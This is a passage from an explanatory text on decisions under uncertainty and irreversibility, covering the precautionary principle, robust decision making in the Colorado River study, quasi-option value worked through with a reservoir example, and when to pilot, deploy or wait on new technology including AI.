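3. The risk includes outcomes they cannot accept.

The chemical meets the first condition and perhaps the third. It fails the second, because the city badly needs the water, so Gardiner's version gives no reason to ban it.

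He thinks climate change plausibly meets all three. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, and the probabilities of abrupt change are unknown. For the second condition, he relies on an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 per cent of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had calculated that a permanent loss of that size would delay the income per head Americans would otherwise reach in 2060 until 2062.

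Gardiner's reply avoids the charge of paralysis, but his principle covers far fewer cases than many of its supporters have in mind, because most disputed technologies promise something that people want. *There is no core to precaution* objects that no single rule can capture precaution, and points to the varied precautions people take in navigation. Gardiner answers some critics by saying that they are really disputing whether his conditions hold in a given case, which is at least a definite question for the regulator to investigate.

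Some formal versions of the principle also conflict with other reasonable rules of choice, as Martin Peterson proved in 2006. One such version requires avoiding the option more likely to end in catastrophe, and permits either option if catastrophe is equally likely. Suppose two licences each carry a 1 per cent chance of mass poisoning, but one is more likely to end the water shortage. This version permits either, though almost everyone would insist on the better one. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict remains when people cannot compare all the probabilities or all the values. Supporters could use the benefits to break ties, but Stewart also proves a result against a second version, which has no rule about ties. The example is less troubling for Gardiner's principle, which applies only where people care little about the benefits.

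Someone also has to decide which threats count. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, all scholars of the principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. If the regulator adds to the original table a future in which the chemical causes a mass poisoning, where the outcome is −1,000 for permitting, −300 for conditions and 0 for a ban, the regret rule switches from conditions to the ban, however unlikely that future is. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities in this way may only be replacing them with an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They prove that when planners are setting a single quantity, such as how much generating capacity to build, at most two scenarios determine the answer, provided the cost in each scenario keeps rising as the planners move away from the best quantity for that scenario. Adding a hundred moderate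 scenarios would therefore not change the answer.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, of the American research organisation RAND, developed another approach, called robust decision making, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts look for the futures in which a plan would fail, rather than asking which future is most likely. They want an option that does acceptably across many plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

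The analysts first list the options, the things nobody can predict and the results people care about. For each result, they and the people affected agree on what counts as failure. The regulator might say, for example, that a loss of more than 20 is unacceptable.

The analysts then run each option through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time. For the chemical, they could vary how toxic it is, how many years pass before anyone falls ill, and how fast the plants spread. If experts disagree about how the chemical affects the body, the analysts can run a separate model for each theory.

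Next they search the results for the circumstances in which an option fails. They might find that permitting with conditions usually fails when illness takes more than ten years to appear, because by then the city has built more plants. This is more useful than an average because the regulator learns what to worry about and which experts to ask.

Finally, the analysts repair the option and test it again. The regulator could forbid new plants until long-term studies finish. Suppose this changes the payoffs from 60 and −30 to 50 and −15. The option then stays within the limit of 20, but the city gives up 10 if the chemical is harmless. Under the regret rule, the regulator would reject the repair, because the largest regret rises from 40 to 50. The decision therefore depends heavily on the limit of 20, and the regulator has to defend it just as the water authority had to defend a floor for the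 valley. The analysts repeat the cycle until further repairs no longer seem worthwhile.

The Colorado River study is one of the largest uses of the method. In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river completed this study of its supply and demand up to 2060, with help from RAND. The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two ways of operating the main reservoirs to produce 23,508 futures.

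The analysts found that a few conditions explained many of the failures. For example, the upper states were most likely to miss the deliveries they owe downstream when the river's long-term average flow fell below about 17 billion cubic metres a year and there was also an eight-year drought in which it averaged less than about 14 billion. The analysts then tested four portfolios of remedies. As in adaptive planning, they added measures within each future as warning signs appeared. The portfolios made failure less common but did not eliminate it. All four included large savings of water in cities and on farms, so people who disagreed about the climate could still agree to begin there. In 2013 the bureau and the states set up working groups on both kinds of saving. The study did not settle which users would have to give up water.

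The share of runs in which a plan fails depends on which runs the analysts chose, so a plan's failure in 30 per cent of runs does not mean it has a 30 per cent chance of failing. In the Colorado study, 1,244 of the flow sequences came from one set of tree-ring records and 112 came from climate models. Counting failures across all the runs would have given that set of tree-ring records about eleven times as much weight as the climate models. Reporting the results separately for each source of evidence avoids this.

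### Public decisions on AI, and hidden probabilities

Nordström (2021) argues in *AI under great uncertainty* that governments face an especially severe lack of knowledge when they decide whether and how to use AI in public services. She uses "great uncertainty" to describe decisions where several basic things are unknown, such as the possible outcomes, the available options or even what the problem is. She is writing about systems with narrow tasks, such as facial recognition, not the most capable general-purpose models.

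Nordström gives three reasons why AI policy involves so much uncertainty. People do not agree on what AI is, so officials cannot say exactly what a policy covers or list all the alternatives. The results are hard to foresee, because a system may find patterns its designers did not intend it to use, and nobody can test it in every setting. Technology also changes faster than regulation, and private companies do most of the development, making choices officials cannot predict. Nordström thinks better definitions and agreements could reduce some of this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about what is possible. Officials who treat the problem as a simple lack of facts may therefore lose a great deal by delaying and learn little.

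She seems right that further study has limits, but she goes too far in concluding that more information will not reduce the uncertainty. A city can measure how often a facial recognition system misidentifies people of different ages and skin colours, and the error rates may be reason enough to reject it.

A more general objection is that officials who refuse to state a probability still act on one without showing it. Suppose a welfare office is considering using AI to select benefit claims for checking, with the payoffs in the first table. If it imposes conditions, it acts like someone who thinks the chance of harm is between 36 and 67 per cent. An official who privately thinks the chance is 5 per cent should have permitted the system, and one who thinks it is 80 per cent should have banned it. Nobody can challenge these estimates if the officials don't state them. The objection also has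 theoretical support, because Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain requirements of rationality acts as if they were maximising expected value, on their own scale of value, with some set of probabilities.

Defenders can reply that the conditions are open to dispute, and that inventing a probability to fill a gap is no more honest than giving none. Also, not every choice implies a hidden probability. Once the list included the subsidy, the regret rule picked an option that no probability could justify. There was therefore no hidden probability in that case, but the result shows that the rule can be unreasonable in another way.

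The office can often avoid the problem by stating a range. If its experts put the chance of harm anywhere between 10 and 60 per cent, a ban is never the best option within that range. Anderson and Zachary describe a cautious rule that compares each option's worst expected value within such limits. At 60 per cent the expected values are −20 for permitting, 0 for a ban and 6 for conditions, so conditions are the best choice under the rule. If the top of the range were 70 per cent, conditions would be worth −3 and the ban would be the best choice. The experts therefore need to agree only on whether the probability could be above two thirds.

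A range does not help with outcomes that nobody has thought to list, and Nordström's argument is strongest for these cases. She suggests spreading the decision over time. Officials could postpone it, as the European Parliament proposed in 2021 when it asked the European Commission to consider a moratorium on public authorities' use of facial recognition in public spaces. They could also decide provisionally and review the decision later, or split it into a planned sequence of smaller ones. Frequent review can weaken people's commitment to carrying out a policy, so she recommends setting the criteria for revision in advance. She does not recommend relying on postponement alone, because much of the uncertainty will remain. She says officials should first ask whether waiting is likely to change the decision.

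## Calculating whether to wait before an irreversible choice

The water authority can often calculate whether waiting is likely to be better than building now. The usual test of a public project is its expected net benefit, which compares building now with never building. It leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence and building later if the project still looks worthwhile.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of a project, and that an efficient policy will then usually restrict the project. In a paper published the same year, Claude Henry called this the "irreversibility effect". If a step is irreversible and useful information will arrive later, taking the step now is justified only if its expected net benefit is positive and the benefit of acting early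 outweighs the loss of the chance to use that information.

### The reservoir in two periods

Suppose hydrologists are studying whether the river in the hills is drying up, and will know in five years. If the authority builds the dam now, it gains a net benefit of 10 over those five years. After that, with probability 0.6, the flow holds up and the reservoir is worth 40. With probability 0.4, the river dwindles and the authority has flooded the valley for a reservoir that is often half empty, which counts as −50.

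These figures include everything the authority has managed to value, and leaving the valley alone is valued at 0. They are already discounted, so later gains and losses count for less than immediate ones. For simplicity, the later values are the same whether the authority builds now or in five years.

Let b be the net benefit in the first period and X the net benefit in the second. The authority does not yet know X, but its expected value, E[X], is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4. If the authority builds only when X is positive, it gets max(X, 0), the larger of X and 0.

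| Course of action | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | b + E[X] | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Wait, learn X, then choose | E[max(X, 0)] | 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24 |
| Wait, then choose without learning anything | max(E[X], 0) | 4 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

Under the usual test the authority should build, because 14 is more than 0. But waiting for the study is worth 24. By waiting, the authority gives up a guaranteed 10 but avoids a 40 per cent chance of losing 50, which is an average loss of 20.

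In general, building now is better only if b + E[X] > E[max(X, 0)]. This simplifies to b > E[max(−X, 0)], so the first-period benefit has to exceed the expected loss that waiting would avoid. The size of the possible gain doesn't affect the choice, because the authority could collect it either way. If the reservoir were worth 400 instead of 40 when the river holds up, building now would be worth 230 and waiting 240, so waiting would still be better by 10.

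Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the original model and prove that the prospect of learning never makes waiting less valuable. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies here that E[max(X, 0)] is at least as large as max(E[X], 0). Intuitively, someone who receives free information can always ignore it, so they cannot do worse on average than someone who receives none.

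### Two figures for the value of waiting

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways, and for the reservoir one figure is twice the other.

Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is what the authority gains from learning if it does not build now. Waiting is worth 24 with the study and 4 without it, so the quasi-option value is 20.

The other measure comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), which compares a chance to invest with a financial option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Their option value is the best the authority can do if it may wait and learn, minus the best it can do if it must build now or never. For the reservoir, this is max(14, 24) − max(14, 0) = 10.

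*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains the difference. The quasi-option value measures only the benefit of learning, while the Dixit and Pindyck figure is the value of waiting minus what the authority could have gained by building now. To connect the two, Traeger defines a "simple option value", the value of being able to build later even if no information arrives. Here it is 4, because waiting without learning is worth 4 and never building is worth 0.

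Each measure has its own decision rule:

- With the quasi-option value, the authority should build now only if the project's ordinary net value is greater than the quasi-option value and the simple option value together. Here 14 is less than 20 + 4, so it should wait.
- With the Dixit and Pindyck value, the authority should wait whenever the figure is above zero. Here it is 24 − 14 = 10, so it should wait.

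The two rules give the same answer because both compare 14 with 24. If the Dixit and Pindyck value is zero, the authority applies the usual test and builds if the ordinary net value is positive.

The quasi-option value alone is not enough to decide whether to wait. If the first-period benefit were 18, building now would be worth 22, which is more than the quasi-option value of 20, but waiting would still be better at 24. If the benefit were 30, building now would be worth 34, so the authority should go ahead even though the quasi-option value would still be 20.

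Even economists have confused the two measures. Fisher argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that they were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate corrected this in 2005, according to Traeger. Fisher's proof cancels terms that are equal only if the decision-maker would wait even without the prospect of news. The authority would not wait without the study, because it would gain 14 by building now and 4 by waiting.

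The names can still cause confusion, so readers of a published estimate should check which definition it uses. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment. For the reservoir that is 10, the same as the Dixit and Pindyck figure.

The difference also affects how much the authority should pay for the study. If it is free to build now, it should pay at most 10, because the study raises the value of its best course from 14 to 24. If a court has already ordered it to wait five years, it could pay up to 20, because the study raises that value from 4 to 24. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point when they call the quasi-option value a conditional value of information, because it assumes that the decision-maker has not taken the irreversible step.

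### When building now becomes the better choice

The authority can calculate how far each of these figures would have to change to reverse the decision. The British government calls the break-even point a "switching value", and its manual for appraising public spending, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), tells officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option. In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a project with an initial cost of £2 million would stop being worthwhile if that cost rose above £2.582 million.

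For the reservoir, the switching value of the first-period benefit, b, is 20. Building now is worth b + 4 and waiting is worth 24, so building now is better if b is above 20. A severe water shortage might raise b above 20, since the reservoir would then be much more useful in its first five years.

Whether to build now or wait depends on the probability p that the river holds up. Building now is worth 10 + 40p − 50(1 − p), or 90p − 40, and waiting is worth 40p. By the usual test, building is worthwhile once p is above 44 per cent, but it is better than waiting only if p is above 80 per cent. The usual test therefore gives the wrong answer when p is between 44 and 80 per cent. Hydrologists who disagree about the chance that the river dwindles could still agree to wait, provided they all put it above 20 per cent.

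So far the study has been perfectly accurate, which real studies are not. Suppose it gives the right answer with probability q, whatever the river is doing, and the authority builds only if the result is favourable. It then gains 40 with probability 0.6q and loses 50 with probability 0.4(1 − q). The value of waiting is:

40 × 0.6q − 50 × 0.4(1 − q) = 44q − 20

The value of waiting equals 14, the value of building now, when q is 34/44, or about 77 per cent. If the study is less accurate than that, building now is better. If it is right less than about 55 per cent of the time, the authority should ignore it and build after five years whatever the result, so waiting is worth only 4. If its accuracy is between 55 and 77 per cent, the study is useful to an authority that has to wait anyway, but one that can build now should do so.

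The advantage of waiting shrinks quickly as the study becomes less accurate. If the study is right 80 per cent of the time, a favourable result raises the probability that the river will hold up from 60 to about 86 per cent, and an unfavourable one lowers it to about 27 per cent. Despite these shifts, waiting is now worth only 15.2, and its advantage over building has fallen from 10 to 1.2. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treats imperfect information more generally, using Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after each signal. The incentive to remain flexible increases with the quality of the expected information.

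Whether to wait also depends on how costly the choice is to reverse. Suppose the authority could respond to bad news by removing the dam and restoring the valley at a cost of k, where k is no more than 50. Building now would then be worth 10 + 0.6 × 40 − 0.4k, or 34 − 0.4k. Waiting would be better only if k were above 25. If removal were free, building now would be worth 34 and there would be no reason to wait.

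Delay also makes benefits worth less, because people generally prefer them sooner. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 upfront and then returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Starting now has an expected net value of 1. With perfect information, the project would go ahead only if it were going to succeed, so waiting for that information has an expected net value of half of 4 − 1, or 1.5, before discounting. Waiting is therefore better only if a benefit at the later date counts for more than two thirds of the same benefit today. At the Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year, the information has to arrive within about 12 years.

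### Why waiting can pay without any aversion to risk

A risk-neutral decision-maker treats a 40 per cent chance of losing 50 as equivalent to a certain loss of 20. All the calculations above use that assumption, and waiting is still the better choice because the authority can reject the reservoir after bad news and keep the gain after good news.

More uncertainty can therefore make waiting more valuable, even to someone who does not mind risk. Suppose the reservoir will be worth +90 if the river holds up and −125 if it does not, with the same probabilities as before. The expected value is still 4, so building now is worth 14, as before, but the value of waiting rises to 0.6 × 90, or 54.

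Environmental economists also used "option value" for an older idea, which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964 and which, unlike quasi-option value, depends on attitudes to risk. It is the difference between what people would pay in advance to keep something available and the benefit they expect from it. This difference can be negative, but quasi-option value cannot, because the authority can always ignore what it learns.

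The prospect of better information can be a reason to conserve even if that information may turn out to favour development. Graham-Tomasi's example is tropical forests, whose ecological value is poorly understood compared with the value of their timber and land. The prospect of better research is a reason to keep more of the forests for now, even though the research might show that they are worth less than people currently believe.

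Waiting helps only if the authority still has a choice later. A developer might buy the dam site, or planning permission might expire. If the chance that the authority can still build in five years is below about 58 per cent, waiting is worth less than 14.

The information must also be able to change the decision. If the reservoir would be worth +60 in one future and +5 in the other, the authority would build it in both. The study would then have no value for this decision, and waiting would only lose the first-period benefit. Similarly, the OECD says that delay brings no gain when nobody can resolve the ignorance.

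Waiting also helps only if the authority can act on the findings. It may find it hard to cancel the reservoir if ministers have promised it or if the authority has signed contracts with heavy penalties. If m is the probability that the authority would build even after bad news, waiting is worth 24 − 20m, which is less than the 14 from building now when m is above one half. On these figures, an authority that will probably build whatever the hydrologists find should build now, though regaining the ability to stop would be better.

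The model also assumes that the information will arrive whether or not the authority builds, so the authority can learn by waiting, and that the delay itself does no permanent harm. Fisher and Hanemann describe the first assumption as very important. They think it is reasonable for wild land, where researchers can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone developing its habitat.

Their proof that the prospect of learning favours less development also applies only to a choice between full development and none. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) finds that some conclusions about option value need to be modified when the size of the project can vary. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect is more general than most economists recognise, but can fail when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period for more in another. A city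 that urgently needs water now might be in that position. The authority should therefore include smaller dams in the calculation rather than assume that the result for the full reservoir applies to them.

### How governments use the method

The OECD recommends drawing a decision tree, with squares for choices and circles for events outside the decision-maker's control. In its example, the tree starts with a government's choice to convert a forest to farmland, preserve it for good, or wait. If it waits, the government learns whether the forest has high or low value, then chooses again.

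The analyst works backwards through the decision tree. For each possible piece of news, they find the best later choice: preserve the forest if its value is high, or convert it if its value is low. They then multiply the value of each choice by the probability of the news that leads to it, add the results, and compare the total with the value of committing now. An easy mistake is to average the outcomes before making the later choices, which leaves out the benefit of learning.

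HM Treasury suggests using decision trees when a choice is impossible or expensive to reverse. It also describes real options analysis, which values the flexibility to change a project as new information arrives, and considers it useful for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse. *Incorporating real options into flood risk management decision making* notes that guidance from the Treasury and the environment department proposed the method for climate change adaptation in 2009.

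Keeping options open can mean acting now, as an example from flood defence shows. *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* compares a standard wall, which has an expected net value of −25, with a wall that costs 50 now and can be upgraded later. If the effects of climate change turn out to be severe, upgrading brings a net payoff of 120. If they are mild, upgrading would lose 40, so nobody upgrades. With equal probabilities, the flexible wall is worth 0.5 × 120 − 50 = +10. If the builders had to commit to the upgrade today, it would be worth 0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 40 − 50 = −10, so the investment is worthwhile only because they can decide later.

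The result is sensitive to the assumed 50 per cent chance of severe effects. The flexible wall is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 42 per cent. The briefing notes warn that real decisions are more complex, with uncertainty about storm surges as well as sea level. HM Treasury cautions that the probabilities in real options analysis can introduce "spurious accuracy". ATAP's *Real options assessment*, an Australian guide to appraising transport projects, also lists reliance on subjective probabilities as a limitation.

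Officials can value flexibility less formally. *Accounting for the effects of climate change* (2025), from Defra, the British environment department, recommends giving some extra weight to options that can change over time or cope with several futures. Officials can put a figure on this advantage or simply consider it when they choose. Leaving out the figure avoids false precision, but makes it easy to give a favoured option as much extra weight as it needs to come out ahead.

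Defra says that Britain's climate up to 2040 should be much the same whatever happens to emissions, but the scenarios diverge considerably after that. Anyone who delays building a sea wall to see which scenario is coming true may therefore wait a long time for useful evidence.

### Why estimates are rare

Published estimates of quasi-option value are scarce, and most depend heavily on assumptions. Fisher and Hanemann calculated one for a remote part of Mexico where researchers had found a wild relative of maize. Breeders hoped to use it to produce a crop that regrows every year without replanting. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit. The expected future benefits were $3.11 billion from development and $0.76 billion from preservation, but the quasi-option value was still $328 million. Developing the land at once was justified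 only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

The authors called the example partly hypothetical and admitted that they were "cheating" because researchers had already discovered the plant. A real decision-maker would have had to estimate the value of undiscovered species. The calculation shows that the method can produce a figure, but the figure is weak evidence of what that land was worth.

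Other studies disagree about how much quasi-option value matters. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found in 2002 that uncertainty justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, people wanted a discount for committing to the improvement immediately instead of taking another year to learn more, and this discount was more than 75 per cent of the total they would pay. That survey had only 158 respondents and measured their uncertainty about how much they would value cleaner water, so it is weak evidence for how much an authority should pay to postpone flooding a valley.

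The OECD gives another reason for the scarcity, taken from a textbook by Freeman and colleagues. Quasi-option value is the gain from making decisions in a better order, not a separate benefit, like timber or recreation, that analysts can estimate and add to a project's other benefits. An analyst who has worked through the whole decision tree already knows whether to wait and doesn't need to calculate the quasi-option value too.

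## When waiting is the worse choice

Waiting was better for the reservoir because hydrologists would learn about the river whether or not the authority built anything, and the authority could still build five years later. If either assumption is false, building now may be better, and a small trial may be better still.

### Information that only action can produce

Suppose the authority is unsure about the ground instead of the river. The valley floor is limestone, which may leak, and engineers cannot tell without flooding some of it. The figures are the same as before, with a leak in place of a dwindling river. After five years of waiting the authority would know no more than it does today, so waiting is worth only 4, compared with 14 for building now.

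In learning by doing, information arrives only if someone acts. The economist A. Myrick Freeman used such a case in 1984 to challenge Arrow and Fisher's argument for preservation. In his model, nobody learns anything while the land is untouched, but any development, however small, reveals everything. Leaving all the land alone is therefore never the best choice, and the owner should develop either all of it or the smallest possible piece.

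Fisher and Hanemann replied in 1985 that Freeman had confused quasi-option value with the net advantage of preserving the land. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the net advantage can be. They agreed with his main point, that learning by doing strengthens the case for some development, but thought that how much this mattered depended on two empirical questions.

Fisher and Hanemann thought that in most disputes over wild land, development is not the only source of the information, because the main uncertainty is usually about what would be lost, and researchers can study that without any development. An oil company, by contrast, may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether a site holds enough oil to sell. A developer who claims that only building will settle the matter should therefore say which uncertainty it would settle.

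The choice also depends on how much development the information requires. Suppose the authority could flood one small side valley and find out for certain whether the limestone leaks. If this pilot costs c, including any damage it does, it is worth 24 − c. It is better than building now if c is below 10, and better than waiting if c is below 20. If engineers would have to flood most of the valley to learn anything, c would be far too high.

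Geologists might also settle the question without any flooding, by studying similar valleys. If the chance that they do so within five years is q, waiting is worth 4 + 20q, which is more than building now when q is above one half. The pilot is better than waiting only if its cost, c, is below 20(1 − q). When q is 70 per cent, for example, waiting is worth 18, so the pilot is better only if it costs less than 6.

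Attanasi and Montesano (2010) study this mixed case in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*. They define testing value as what a decision-maker gains from being able to learn by developing, in addition to any information that arrives anyway. In their model, the chance of learning rises in proportion to the share of the resource that people develop.

Their formulas show that testing can lead to more or less preservation. Suppose a forest is equally likely to be worth 1 more than the farmland that could replace it, or at least 1 less. Research has a 50 per cent chance of revealing which, and clearing the whole forest would raise that chance by 33 percentage points. If keeping the forest during the research costs 0.3 in lost income, an owner who could learn only from the research would clear it all, because the expected gain from keeping it is 0.25. An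 owner who can also learn from clearing should clear 65 per cent and keep the rest. If keeping the forest costs 0.2 instead, the owner who learns only from research would keep all of it, while the owner who can also learn from clearing should clear 35 per cent.

Under Attanasi and Montesano's formulas, the test that replaces complete destruction always destroys at least half of the resource, although they describe it as destroying only a small part. This minimum follows from their assumption about how learning increases with clearing. A smaller test could be best if the first few hectares revealed most of what there was to know.

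### Deploy, pilot or wait

A pilot can also be useful because it teaches people how to do something. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company deciding when to adopt AI while the technology is improving. The company has three choices:

- It can deploy now. It pays a large cost that it cannot recover and starts earning at once, but its system will capture only part of the later improvement in AI.
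- It can run a pilot. It pays a small cost and earns nothing yet, but becomes better at using AI, and can then adopt the improved technology or drop the idea.
- It can wait, which costs nothing, and adopt later if that looks profitable. It will see how AI has improved, but will be no better at using it.

The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills it builds raise the expected value of the later decision by more than the pilot costs. To be the best choice, it must also be better than deploying now, which would bring in income immediately. The table shows Tewari's illustrative values for the three choices. The level of AI is 1 today, and the pilot costs 0.12.

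| Expected level of AI next period | Share of improvement a system deployed now would capture | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

In the second row, the skills from the pilot add 0.223 to the value of the later decision, well above their cost. In the first row, AI improves so slowly that these skills add only 0.017. Deploying now is best if the company can upgrade its system easily, as in the third and fifth rows.

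Faster progress can make a company less eager to commit. When the expected level of AI rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and a system would capture only 20 per cent of the improvement, the value of deploying rises by 0.114 and the value of the pilot by 0.609. Competition has the opposite effect, because a company that delays may lose customers to rivals. In the fourth row, waiting becomes worse than deploying once the loss from delay exceeds 0.144, but the pilot remains better than deploying until that loss reaches 0.71.

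In this model, a pilot is worth very little if it produces an impressive demonstration but no skills the company can use after the technology changes. Tewari assumes that the company knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it, and that an easily upgraded system costs no more than any other. He works for an investment firm that focuses on AI, and his figures are not estimates from real companies. The model also counts only the company's own gains and losses, so it cannot be used to decide when to release a system that might harm other people.

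### When waiting also closes off options

The authority may also lose the site to a developer while it waits. If the probability of this is w, waiting is worth 24(1 − w), so building now is better once w is above 10/24, or about 42 per cent.

This is two-sided irreversibility, since the authority loses the valley for good if it builds and may lose the reservoir for good if it waits. The authority could also remove the second danger by reserving the site. If w is 50 per cent, it should be willing to pay up to 10 to do so, because waiting with the site secured is worth 24 and building now is worth 14.

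An overall estimate of w can be misleading. The authority will want the site only if the river stays healthy, so it should estimate the chance of losing the site in that case. Suppose the overall chance is 30 per cent, but the developer will buy only if the river stays healthy. The relevant chance is then 50 per cent and waiting is worth 12, so building now is better, even though the overall chance is below the threshold.

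Waiting may also cause permanent harm. While the authority waits, the city might pump so much groundwater that the rock beneath it compacts and can never hold as much again. If waiting carries a one-in-four chance of such harm but no risk of losing the site, building now is better when the harm is greater than 40.

Climate policy has had this problem on a much larger scale. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, and money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes how these two facts give governments opposing reasons when they expect to learn more about the climate. Governments may want to emit less today in case the damage proves severe, or to invest less in pollution control in case the damage proves mild and the equipment is wasted.

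Whether to invest now or wait depends on the size and probability of each possible loss. Suppose investing now wastes 20 if the damage is mild, and waiting causes a permanent loss of 60 if the damage is severe. If s is the probability of severe damage, investing now has an expected loss of 20(1 − s) and waiting has an expected loss of 60s. Investing now is better if s is above 25 per cent.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) reports that models from the 1990s often favoured delay. Kolstad assumed that governments could not relax emissions controls once imposed, which made precaution the wrong policy in his model. Ulph and Ulph found in 1997 that the prospect of learning could even justify higher emissions today. Later models that include both irreversible controls and irreversible environmental damage give no general answer, because the result depends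 on which matters more.

The permanence of emissions had little effect in some of these models because it restricts a government only if that government later wants to take carbon dioxide out of the air and cannot. Gollier and colleagues thought in 2000 that governments were rather unlikely to want this. That assumption now looks doubtful, because many plans for meeting the temperature goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement rely on removing carbon dioxide on a large scale.

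Solar panels have also become far cheaper since the 1990s, partly because manufacturers learned from making more of them, so some of the savings that people might have waited for depended on early investment. A new coal power station, meanwhile, is a long-lived investment that its owners may regret. This strengthens the case for investing early, though it does not show how much investment is enough.

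### When better information favours acting more today

Even when information arrives by itself, expecting it does not always favour the more cautious choice. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a condition that determines which choice it favours. He considered the best value a decision-maker can achieve later, given what they do today and what they will believe by then, and asked how much that value changes if they do slightly more today. Better information favours doing less today if that change is a concave function of their later beliefs, and doing more if it is convex.

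Better information makes later beliefs more varied, because people end up nearly sure of one thing or another instead of staying in the middle. This spread lowers the average of a concave function, which curves downwards, and raises the average of a convex one.

The original reservoir, with its uncertain river, meets the concave condition. Building now changes the later value by E[X] − max(E[X], 0), which equals min(E[X], 0). Without the study, this is min(4, 0) = 0, so building now is better than waiting by the first-period benefit of 10. With the study, it averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−50) = −20, so even with the benefit of 10, building now is worse than waiting by 10.

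The condition is harder to apply to substances that build up over time. Gollier and colleagues study a product that people consume in two periods and that may prove toxic. The damage depends on total consumption, and research will reveal more about it before the second period. They ask whether better research should make people consume less in the first period.

The prospect of better research has two opposing effects on how much people sacrifice now. They will be able to adjust their later consumption to the findings, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to sacrifice now. But their later consumption will also vary more with the findings, and this added uncertainty may make them more careful today, much as people save more when their future income is uncertain.

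Gollier and colleagues prove that better research justifies consuming less today only if the second effect is strong enough. They measure this effect by prudence (how strongly future uncertainty leads people to save) and compare it with risk aversion (how much people dislike a gamble). If v is the utility people get from consumption, absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. For the effect to be strong enough, P must be greater than 2A.

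In a common family of utility functions, relative risk aversion is a constant, γ. At consumption x, P = (γ + 1)/x and 2A = 2γ/x, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so it is unclear whether real people meet the condition. In their simulation with γ = 0.5, the best available research reduced first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When people also could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed, consumption fell to less than 2. With γ = 2 and no limit on removal, better research raised first-period consumption.

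The condition is enough to justify precaution only in some cases, such as when the damage has just two possible levels. For most utility functions, the prospect of better research justifies less consumption today in some situations and more in others. These results concern only the effect of improving the research. Even when that prospect justifies consuming a little more, people may still be right to consume much less than they would if they knew the product was safe.

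### The record of early and late warnings

Regulators make a similar choice when a product already in use may be harmful, because people remain exposed while regulators wait for proof. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) examined 14 such cases. In every one, there were early warnings but nobody took preventive action. One case was asbestos, which has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer. A second volume, announced in the agency's *The Cost of Ignoring the Warning Signs* (2013), has 20 more case studies.

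The agency selected cases where the warnings proved right, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often warnings are right. The editors of the first volume knew this and invited industry representatives to submit cases where precaution had turned out to be unnecessary, but found none suitable. To guard against hindsight, they also asked authors to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, an article from the trade publication edie.

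*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, reviews alleged false alarms. It builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if the suspected risk had been regulated and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that it did not exist.

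Only four of the 88 cases passed. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, scientists had not settled the question. In the rest, governments had not regulated, critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the dispute was really about replacing one risk with another.

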